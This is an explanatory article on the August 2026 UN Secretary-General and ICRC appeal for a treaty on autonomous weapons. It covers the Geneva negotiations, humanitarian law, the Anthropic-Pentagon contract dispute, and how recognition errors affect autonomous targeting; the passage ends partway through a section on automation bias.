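# The UN and ICRC Joint Appeal of August 2026 for Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons

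## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the Geneva talks

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly urged governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They asked for prohibitions on some of these weapons and restrictions on others, and they named a conference in Geneva that November as the best place to begin. When the conference ended on 21 November, governments had decided to draft an instrument over the following two years but had not settled whether it will be legally binding.

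An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. That person normally chooses the area and time, but not the particular truck, radar or soldier it hits. Diplomats in Geneva use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy similarly defines them as systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator taking part.

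Simple weapons can meet this definition. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in the same article, counts the anti-personnel mine as autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. For decades, navies have relied on guns that detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than a crew could react. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told journalists on the day of the appeal that defence weapons on ships had already led to casualties among combatants. He added, according to the summary by UN Geneva (2026), that a weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. According to Rickli, AI-enhanced drones can now pick out a target that nobody specified beforehand and adapt to their surroundings as they do so.

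A treaty that banned every weapon covered by this broad definition would take away a warship's last defence against missiles, so governments with navies would be unlikely to join. The appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric stops short of a blanket ban, as the Associated Press noted in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, though the two can look identical from the ground. A crew in a control station watches the American MQ-9 Reaper's video feed, picks the target and fires the missile. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) attributes the difference to a human-operated "kill switch", which fully autonomous weapons supposedly lack. That test is too strict, because a ship's defensive gun chooses its own targets even though sailors can turn it off. Gisel also pointed out that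 some existing weapons can work either under remote control or on their own, so an inspector could not always classify a weapon by looking at it.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets to people, who approve each attack. For example, a program might compare satellite images with intercepted radio traffic and mark a farmhouse as a likely command post. An officer then reads the entry and orders the strike. An officer who thinks about it for only ten seconds adds little human judgment, but a person still chose the farmhouse, so the software does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

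### Three rules from the laws of war

International humanitarian law governs whom and what the parties to a war may attack, and by what means. It applies to both sides regardless of who started the fighting. Most of the written rules are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Many of these rules have become customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the Additional Protocols. Three of the rules come up whenever diplomats argue about autonomous weapons.

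Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilian property or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. The law also protects wounded or surrendering soldiers, even though they wear the same uniform as those still fighting. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) listed these soldiers among the people whom autonomous weapons aimed at humans would put at risk.

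Proportionality comes in once the target is lawful. Commanders must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. They may not flatten an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper on the roof. No formula converts a sniper into a number of neighbours, so somebody has to make a judgement. (Police officers work under a principle with the same name from human rights law, which asks whether the force they use fits the threat that a person poses. The ICRC had that principle in mind when it warned in the same paper that anti-personnel autonomous weapons might spread from armies to law enforcement.)

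Precautions in attack are the practical steps that put the other two rules into effect. Those who plan or carry out an attack must do what is feasible to check that the target is military. They must also choose the weapon and timing that spare civilians most, for example by waiting to bomb a bridge until a bus has crossed, and stop if the facts change.

All these duties fall on people. Gisel said at the briefing that the law requires humans to decide whether, when and where to use force. This is not especially controversial among governments. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the Geneva talks, reproduces a chair's summary of the 2020 discussions. The summary lists as a possible basis for consensus that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines".

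The rules are harder to apply to autonomous weapons because the last human decision comes earlier, possibly by hours. A soldier with a rifle applies them to the scene in front of him, but a person using an autonomous weapon has to predict what it will encounter, such as whether a bus will be on the bridge or whether the soldiers in the trench will have surrendered by then. How well anyone can predict this depends on how large an area the weapon searches and how long it runs. Gisel therefore wanted a treaty to limit the area and duration of use, as well as the level of force.

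### What the ICRC and the Secretary-General can do

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that five citizens of Geneva founded in 1863. It is a private association under Swiss law, not a UN agency or an arm of any government, but its authority in the laws of war comes from states. The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, mention the ICRC by name and entitle its delegates to visit prisoners of war. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which governments adopted together with the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, give it the task of working for the faithful application of humanitarian law and preparing its development. So when the ICRC proposes a new rule on weapons, it is doing a job that governments gave it, and it can draw on what its delegates see in war zones.

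The ICRC has no vote, however. The UN's *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the states in the Geneva process lists it among the attending organisations, next to the European Union and separately from the states. It does submit working papers.

A UN Secretary-General has a larger audience but not much more legal power. The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer and allows him to bring to the Security Council any matter he believes threatens international peace. Guterres can also publish reports, offer to mediate and speak out, and he has long called autonomous weapons morally repugnant. He cannot vote in the General Assembly or require a government to negotiate. Even the Assembly, where every member state has a vote, can only recommend that states conclude a treaty.

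Neither of the two can make law, so their appeal could work only by persuading states to act. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs said at the briefing that its purpose was to move the process forward and that the decision would lie with states. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft then before the Geneva talks. Of these, 66 belonged to the treaty under which the talks take place, a little more than half of its members. That might have been enough if the talks worked by majority vote, but they do not.

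### The Convention and its meetings

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. It concerns weapons that, in the words of its full title, "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". The main text contains general provisions and bans no weapon. The rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which bind only the states that accept them. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols to join the convention. States added the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had brought such lasers into general use. Most supporters of the Geneva process hope for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons.

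The Group of Governmental Experts does most of the detailed work. The states parties created it in 2016 after three years of informal meetings. Despite its name, the Group consists of government delegations and is open to every state party. States outside the Convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The Group meets for ten days a year. It can recommend a text but cannot adopt a treaty, and it decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state formally objects. In 2021 the Group met in three sessions but, according to Digital Watch, could not agree on any conclusions or recommendations.

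By 2018 delegations had put forward four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing obligations apply, and no further measures, on the view that humanitarian law already covers these weapons in full. Delegations were still considering much the same options in 2022. In 2023 the states parties avoided settling the disagreement by giving the Group a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

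Because of that last phrase, delegations could work on the same draft whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one, and leave the argument over its legal force to the Review Conference. The Group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised this "rolling text" from 2024 until the Group adopted an agreed version on 4 September 2026.

States parties normally hold a Review Conference every five years to examine how the Convention is working and decide on new work. The agenda for the seventh, set out in the UN's report, included an item for proposals for additional protocols, so the states could have opened treaty negotiations there if they had all agreed. Al Arabiya reported that the sixth, in December 2021, had agreed only to continue discussions. An annual meeting handles the Convention's business in the years between, but it barely did so in 2025. Three regional groups told the secretariat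 that September that they had no candidate to chair it. Uganda's ambassador eventually took the post on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and skip the general debate.

The Review Conference also decides by consensus. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in November 2026, and the states settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

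### Timeline, 2013 to November 2026

- **2013:** The Convention's states parties agree to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.
- **2014–2016:** Experts meet informally once a year.
- **December 2016:** The Fifth Review Conference creates the Group of Governmental Experts.
- **November 2017:** The Group holds its first session.
- **November 2019:** The states parties endorse the Group's guiding principles, which do not bind them.
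- **December 2021:** The Sixth Review Conference ends without opening negotiations.
- **October 2023:** Guterres and Spoljaric issue their first joint appeal and ask for new rules by 2026.
- **November 2023:** The states parties instruct the Group to formulate a set of elements of an instrument.
- **September 2025:** In a joint statement that Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported, 42 states say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.
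- **Late 2025:** The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, calls on the states parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".
- **25 August 2026:** Guterres and Spoljaric renew their appeal.
- **4 September 2026:** The Group adopts its final report, with the set of elements, by consensus.
- **16–21 November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference agrees on a two-year drafting mandate and leaves the legal status of the result open.

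## What the appeal says and how it differs from the 2023 appeal

The August 2026 appeal is a joint statement of about 500 words. Guterres and Spoljaric sound more urgent in it than they did in October 2023, but they ask governments for less. In 2023 they wanted a finished treaty by 2026 and described some of the weapons it should ban. In the new appeal they ask governments to start negotiating, but they set no deadline for finishing and do not list the weapons to ban.

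Alessandra Vellucci, who directs the UN Information Service in Geneva, read the statement aloud at a press briefing there on 25 August, six days before the Group of Governmental Experts was due to open its last session. Régimbal and Gisel then took questions, which UN Geneva (2026) summarised. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) also reported on the briefing.

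The day before the appeal, the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system was guiding a drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July. Louis (2026), in *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons*, linked the report and the appeal by their timing. A journalist at the briefing asked about such a case in Ukraine, but neither official could comment. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the statement does not mention the strike and the diplomatic calendar is enough to explain the date.

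### The claims and the evidence for them

Guterres and Spoljaric begin by saying that their fundamental concerns are the same as in 2023 but that "the risks have intensified". They give no figures and name no incident or weapon. Their closest thing to evidence is a remark that advanced technologies on the battlefield are making harm to civilians more likely, but those technologies also include piloted drones and decision-support systems. They then call autonomous weapons "a further escalation". A reader could accept this part of the statement while doubting that an autonomous weapon has ever killed a civilian.

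Their officials were more concrete. In UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, a news item on the briefing, Régimbal says that autonomous functions are becoming cheaper and easier to build into existing weapons. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) says Gisel told reporters that armies already use autonomous weapons and now do so "in broader environments". The environment matters because a drone searching a town has thousands of civilians near it, far more than a ship's gun on the open sea.

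The next claim, that the gap between technology and regulation has widened since 2023, is easier to defend. States adopted no binding rules specifically on autonomous weapons in those three years, so almost any technical progress would have widened the gap. The Brussels Times overstated this when it reported that there had been no action since the 2023 appeal. States assigned the Group to work on a text in November 2023, and Guterres and Spoljaric themselves credit governments with "significant progress" towards a shared understanding of human judgement and control.

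They also predict that accountability will become "increasingly elusive". If an autonomous drone hit a bus that its software had misidentified as a troop carrier, the officer who launched it an hour earlier might never have seen the bus, and the engineers who trained the software would not have chosen the target. A Reuters report on the appeal in The Irish Times noted that human rights groups worry such errors would make it harder to hold anyone to account in a war crimes case. Legal responsibility would remain, however. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote in 2023 that states and individuals "remain accountable for any violations", and they did not withdraw this in 2026. Their newer point is that responsibility would be hard to prove, because a court would have to work out who knew enough to be guilty.

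Guterres and Spoljaric ask governments to begin negotiations "now" and describe the November Review Conference as "the clearest path available". In 2023 they did not choose a forum, but mentioned the Human Rights Council, the Convention and the General Assembly as places where earlier discussions had prepared the ground. At the Review Conference, one government could block their request. Russia and the United States were already among the opponents of new binding instruments, according to The Irish Times, on the ground that existing law is sufficient. Still, Guterres and Spoljaric did not rule out other routes, since they called the conference the "clearest" path and not the only one.

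### The two appeals side by side

The ICRC published both texts, the 2023 one as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* and the 2026 one in a news release. They differ most in how much detail they give.

| | October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous targeting of humans | "a moral line that we must not cross" | "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" |
| Weapons to ban | Machines able to take lives without human involvement; weapons with unpredictable effects | "Clear prohibitions", without a list |
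| Limits on other autonomous weapons | Place, time, duration, types of target and scale of force; human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate | "Restrictions", without a list |
| Where to negotiate | No forum chosen | Review Conference, November 2026, to take the decision |
| When to finish | By 2026 | No date |

Both appeals draw the same line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". In 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric also said that the world was close to crossing it, which implies that it had not yet done so. Gisel took the same view at the briefing, saying that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons targeting people. His example of ships' defensive weapons that had caused casualties among combatants does not contradict this, because such weapons aim at incoming objects rather than people.

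The 2023 appeal followed its moral claim immediately with a legal demand, that international law should prohibit machines "with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". The 2026 statement has no equivalent sentence. It says that machines must not target humans, but not whether the treaty should outlaw every weapon built to do so.

When journalists asked, Gisel said the ICRC wants to ban two categories: weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict, and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* attributed both bans to Guterres and Spoljaric, but neither ban appears in their appeal.

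The 2023 appeal also gave weapons controlled by machine learning as an example of unpredictable weapons. Guterres and Spoljaric called machine learning "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That was too crude to serve as a legal rule. Engineers use training examples, such as thousands of pictures of tanks, to adjust a program's numerical settings, and they can freeze those settings before anyone fires the weapon. The frozen program does not rewrite itself, though it may still misjudge a scene unlike those in its training pictures. A ban on the whole technique would have covered any autonomous drone that picks its targets with a trained image recogniser, however small the area it searched. The 2026 text does not include the example, and a treaty is probably easier to negotiate without it.

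Guterres and Spoljaric call the past three years of work in Geneva "the ideal basis" for negotiations, but the draft then before the Group did not deal with anti-personnel autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Governments could have adopted that draft word for word as a treaty without banning what the appeal calls the crossing of a moral red line. The ICRC was aware of this, and in its working paper for the session it praised the draft but wanted several "critical elements" added.

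Its delegate explained the reasoning in September, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate said the missing prohibitions "can and should be resolved within those negotiations" and should not become a reason for further delay. The plan was to start negotiations and argue about the content there. This is reasonable when governments have discussed a subject for more than ten years, but it risks leaving the prohibitions out, because the agreed draft is the easiest text to adopt and the states that kept a ban out of it will take part in the negotiations.

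### The missing deadline

Guterres recommended the 2026 deadline in July 2023 in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief for UN member states, and repeated it with Spoljaric that October. In August 2024 he again called for a treaty by 2026, in a report that summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) noted that Stop Killer Robots counted China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as still opposed or undecided.

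By 25 August 2026, governments had four months left to meet the 2023 appeal's deadline and had not begun to negotiate. "That deadline is now," Owuamanam (2026) wrote that month in *The machines must not choose who dies*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. Guterres and Spoljaric could not seriously have repeated the old deadline. They could have set a new one, such as the end of 2027, but the closest their statement comes to a date is "This year must mark a turning point." UN Geneva's news item still described the appeal as renewing a "deadline-driven push".

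They did not explain the omission. Régimbal said at the briefing that states would decide on the timeline if they agreed to negotiate, and that the process was unlikely to happen overnight. But that is true of any treaty and was equally true in 2023. More likely, they left out a second deadline because it would have given reluctant governments one more thing to object to in November. The drawback is that under a consensus rule, a government that does not want a treaty loses very little by delaying, and without a date its critics have no deadline to hold it to.

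### Prohibitions and restrictions, not a blanket ban

Guterres and Spoljaric wanted to ban only some autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2026. The Brussels Times wrongly described the 2023 appeal as a call to ban autonomous weapon systems by 2026. The mistake is understandable because Guterres often sounds as if he wants a complete ban when he speaks alone. In July 2026 he said that international law must ban machines that select a target and take a life without human control and judgement. *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reported this as a call for a global ban.

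How much such a ban would cover depends on what counts as human control. Many autonomous weapons would stay legal if choosing the area and time of an attack is enough, but almost none would if a person has to approve each target. In his 2024 report, Guterres asked for a ban on weapons that no human controls or oversees and that armies "cannot" use in line with the laws of war. If a weapon has to meet both conditions, this ban would add little, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal. The 2026 joint statement avoids these problems by leaving the prohibitions undefined.

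### The "architects of this technology"

Guterres and Spoljaric make one argument that does not depend on law or diplomacy. They write that scientists and engineers who develop autonomous weapons "have themselves raised the alarm", and that states cannot remain passive "when the architects of this technology are calling for limits", though they do not name any of these people.

Several public warnings fit at least roughly. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and thousands of their colleagues signed it. Two years later 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, warned the Convention's member states that such weapons could become a third revolution in warfare. Most of these people worked on civilian technology that armies might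 adapt. They match the wording of the 2023 appeal, in which Guterres and Spoljaric referred to the scientists and industry leaders behind advances in robotics and AI. The 2026 phrase, people "developing these systems", is narrower. Read literally, it means weapons engineers, and it is harder to name any who have publicly asked for limits. Régimbal mentioned numerous contacts with industry but did not identify any company.

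The most prominent corporate objection of 2026 came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) excluded the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance of Americans. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum in January 2026 on the terms of all the department's AI contracts. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the department wanted to be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

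Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's $200 million contract or designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not give way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* described the designation as barring all military contractors, suppliers and partners from doing business with Anthropic, but Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude in work for the department.

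The quarrel was about who sets the limits. It did not concern any particular weapon. Pentagon officials said that the two uses were already not permitted, but they would not accept restrictions from a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. (The department's own directive on autonomy in weapons is looser than that answer suggests. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sends some weapons to senior officials for review, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.)

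Anthropic's stated reason, in a statement that Built In quoted, was that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. More reliable models might remove this technical objection, but they would not satisfy Guterres and Spoljaric, who object on moral grounds to machines targeting people at all.

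In March, US District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, two days after the appeal, she found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, as Fortune (2026) reported. She based the decision on free speech, due process and administrative procedure. The ruling did not settle whether armies may use AI in autonomous weapons, and Lin wrote that the department remained free to choose its AI vendor, according to MeriTalk. A week later, a senior official insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The company was also fighting a separate designation, under another statute, in a different court.

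Anthropic only partly fits the phrase about architects, because it develops a general-purpose model rather than weapons, and the limits it defended were in a contract, not a treaty. The dispute still supports the case for a treaty in a way that an open letter cannot, because a supplier's refusal binds only that supplier, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from a competitor. A treaty would bind the government itself if it joined.

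### First reactions

At the Group's last session, in the week after the appeal, 47 states backed a joint statement calling for progress towards negotiations. The African members of the Convention made a similar statement. The appeal deserves little credit for this support, because 42 states had already said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate.

At the September preparatory meeting, 26 governments spoke in one morning's debate on autonomous weapons, and three of them cited the appeal: Austria, Panama and Cuba. All three went slightly beyond its wording. Austria's delegate said that the country would heed the call "to conclude these negotiations as soon as possible". Guterres and Spoljaric had asked governments to begin negotiations and "urgently adopt" a treaty, so this is a fair summary of what they hoped for, but Austria emphasised finishing the negotiations. Panama and Cuba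 both cited the appeal in support of a new protocol to the Convention. The appeal refers only to a "legally binding instrument", although a protocol is the obvious form for one that the Review Conference initiates.

At least nine other governments in the same debate, including Brazil, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, wanted negotiations but did not mention the appeal. Russia and the United States, the most important states to persuade, did not mention it either. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could help armies comply with humanitarian law. The United States wanted more time for experts to work out how existing rules apply, and thought this would almost certainly take several years.

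The ICRC pressed the point again at the meeting. Its delegate said in a dozen ways that the Group had finished its task and ended by calling the old mandate an "ex-mandate", apparently a reference to Monty Python's dead parrot sketch.

Campaigners were already asking for more than Guterres and Spoljaric were. In its August briefing paper, which does not mention the appeal, Stop Killer Robots asked governments to limit the negotiations to one year and use them to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It was also less concerned about the venue, telling governments that the exact route or forum was less important than starting.

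## How a weapon selects and attacks a target without an operator

When an army uses an autonomous weapon, people still choose what kind of thing to attack, but the weapon picks the individual object. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes this choice as the last part of a longer process. NATO staffs start with a large pool of possible targets and narrow it down. Analysts gather intelligence, legal advisers check that a target is lawful, and a commander approves it. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Sari thinks it is unrealistic for now to expect a weapon in the field to carry out the whole process, because it lacks the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters.

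### One attack, step by step

Suppose an officer wants to destroy enemy howitzers somewhere in a valley of farms and woods. Nobody knows exactly where they are, so the officer launches a munition that will circle over the valley, find a howitzer and dive into it.

People make their main decisions before the launch. They decide that howitzers are lawful targets, which is easy, and create a target profile for them. *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (Moyes, 2019) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. These might include a vehicle's shape, heat, speed or radar signature. People also decide how closely an object has to match the profile. Specialists will probably have done most of this long before the launch, and the officer adds an area, say five kilometres by five, and a time limit of forty minutes.

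The attack can already go wrong at this stage without any malfunction. A loose profile might also fit a combine harvester with a long unloading pipe, and the officer may not know that there are harvesters in the valley. In its legal paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that activating such a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack and therefore illegal.

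Once the munition is in the air, its sensors measure things like heat, light and radio waves, and the software has to infer from this data that there is a howitzer. Rain, smoke and camouflage make the data worse. The enemy will also try to deceive the sensors or hack the software, which is partly why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

The software then detects objects, classifies them and selects one to attack. If it finds two howitzers and a fuel truck, it should reject the truck and rank the howitzers by criteria that people set in advance. It can miss a howitzer or mistake a harvester for one. Accepting looser matches usually reduces the number of misses but kills more farmers. According to *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, no human evaluates the sensor data in such an attack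 before the weapon applies force.

A match with the target profile is stronger evidence for some profiles than for others. Sari compares two kinds of weapon. The first, modelled on the Israeli Harpy, searches for the emissions of hostile air-defence radars. A match is strong evidence in this case, because a working radar is identified by its emissions. The second compares camera images with a learned representation of the target type, but appearance is only a proxy for what matters legally. For example, a howitzer on display outside a town hall looks much like one in service.

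Finally the munition dives. Some time may pass between selection and impact, and the munition has to keep tracking the right object while the scene changes. If no person is watching, nobody will notice if the crew climbs out with their hands up or a tractor stops next to the howitzer. The radar-hunting weapon breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but most legally relevant changes don't produce such a clear signal.

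Lawyers disagree about when the legal checks happen in an attack like this. The ICRC says that commanders must assess every strike the weapon might make before they activate it, which is why it wants limits on area and duration. Sari objects that verification applies to a particular object, and nobody knows before the launch which object that will be. The officer can settle in advance that howitzers are lawful targets, but the machine must then do part of the verification. By the same reasoning, nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm until the weapon has selected a target. Sari's account fits the sequence of events better. It also makes such attacks harder to reconcile with the principle that legal duties fall on people, which the ICRC's account protects by limiting the area the weapon can search.

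### Four ways to involve a person

The officer could have attacked the howitzers in other ways, with more human involvement or less.

| Arrangement | Who picks the particular target | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks the target and the weapon homes in | The operator | No attack |
| The machine proposes and a person approves | The machine proposes, the person decides | No attack |
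| A person can veto | The machine | The attack goes ahead |
| Nobody intervenes | The machine | The attack goes ahead |

Only the veto and the attack without intervention involve an autonomous weapon. A missile that a crew fires at a radar they have already found may use its own sensor to improve its aim, but it does not select the target. If the crew misreads a map and the missile hits the wrong radar, that is an ordinary human error.

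A rushed approval adds little, and an officer with a grid reference and a queue of forty other proposals will have to rush.

When a supervisor has only a veto, the weapon attacks unless the supervisor stops it. Apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, according to the ICRC, and armies mostly use them where there are no civilians. This works fairly well on a warship, where the crew can tell that an object approaching at twice the speed of sound is a missile. It would work less well if one supervisor had to watch twelve munitions and spot a harvester on one of twelve screens. If the enemy jams the radio link, the supervisor can no longer intervene.

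How autonomous a weapon is often depends on its settings and the buyer's policy. Sari cites an Israeli bomb with automatic target recognition. In standard use, a pilot assigns each bomb a target, but the manufacturer said that customers' rules would determine whether a bomb that could not find its target may attack something else.

Military writers often say a human is "in the loop" if they must approve an attack and "on the loop" if they can veto it. France maintains that a human must remain in the decision-making loop, Al-Monitor reported. The phrase leaves open how much the human has to know and how long they get to think.

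### Why people are harder to classify than radars

Military radars, tanks, warships and fighter jets remain military from one day to the next, and the ICRC calls them military objectives by nature. They also look or sound different from most civilian objects, so a weapon that searches for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. Trucks are harder to classify, because soldiers may requisition one to reach the front and families may flee in the same model.

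The law on attacking people depends mostly on what they are doing and why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If she means to sell them for her own gain, she is a thief, and soldiers may not attack her as a fighter. If she takes them to help the enemy, she is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses her protection from attack while she does so. Camera footage of the theft would look the same in both cases.

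Recognizing surrender also depends on context. Some states, such as France and Belgium, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, such as the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle can move much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave their arms in pain, and they can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

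Soldiers get these judgements wrong too, and the ICRC concedes that such judgements are already complex for people. Software will probably get better at recognising raised hands, but better image recognition would be much less useful for judging the woman with the crate, because an image does not show her purpose. A soldier at a checkpoint can shout at her, wait or ask a neighbour, while a munition with a few minutes of fuel left has fewer ways to find out.

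### An illustration with 1,000 people

Even software that rarely makes mistakes can flag many civilians if few fighters are present. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose that a town has 1,000 people and 20 of them are fighters. The software flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 fighters and about 20 of the 980 civilians. About half of the people it flags are civilians, even though it classifies roughly 98% of the town correctly.

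| Fighters among 1,000 people | Share of civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 19 | About 20 | About half |
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | About 2 | About 9 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.2% | About 2 | About 2 | About half |

If engineers cut the civilian error rate to 0.2%, the software flags only about two civilians, and about nine in ten of the people it flags are fighters. If all but two of the fighters then leave, the software still flags about two civilians, so about half of the people it flags are civilians again, even though the software hasn't changed.

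An army therefore cannot describe the risk with a single accuracy figure from a test range. It also needs to know roughly how many fighters and civilians will be in the area, and it often sends the weapon to gather that very information. The calculation explains why a weapon that is acceptable over a trench line may be unacceptable over a town. It also understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes a fixed error rate. If the software confuses long tools with rifles, it will flag far more than 2% of civilians at harvest time, when many of them carry such tools.

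### Recognition errors in unfamiliar conditions

Armies seldom publish error rates for their weapons. Public research on similar software suggests that the rates can change enormously when the surroundings do.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained software to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in radar images. The software correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles on the two kinds of terrain it had trained on, sandstone and bare soil, but 22.8% in new surroundings (a factory, a city and a wood).

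To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the software on the backgrounds alone. On the benchmark's standard test, where the training and test images come from the same places, it still named the missing vehicle correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The software could evidently learn which patch of ground went with which vehicle. This reduced its accuracy in the new surroundings, where hiding the background instead raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8% there.

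Shaya also tested what happens when the training pictures have gaps. For a few vehicle types, the software had no training pictures from the angle used in the test, but it had them for the rest. It mostly mislabelled those few as types it had seen from that angle. In the valley, the software would label a harvester as a howitzer because it had seen howitzers from above but harvesters only from the side.

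Telling 40 cars, buses and trucks apart is harder than telling a howitzer from a harvester, and no sensible army would field a system that was right 23% of the time. The standard test gave little indication of this poor performance, which is more worrying because an army that tested its weapon only on familiar ground could believe it was excellent.

Software also makes mistakes when detecting targets in camera images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 frames of military footage from France and Norway. None of the software could have trained on the footage, which was new and private. The software only had to find people and vehicles, not identify which were military. The best scored nearly 30% on average precision, a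 measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, where 100% is perfect. All of it struggled with small objects seen from the air, as a drone would see them.

The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and from European institutes and defence companies, concluded that training on military images is still crucial. An army with a large archive of its own footage should therefore do considerably better. The result is more useful for judging what a militia could do with free software than what such an army could do.

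Conditions can also differ within one war. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran an off-the-shelf model on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. It classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in one video and 88% in another, but only 45% in the third. They attributed the difference to video quality. The sample is small, and they did not train the model for the task, but an officer who had seen only the results from the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

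### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A person who checks the software's proposals may still miss mistakes like these, because people tend to trust automated advice too much, even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

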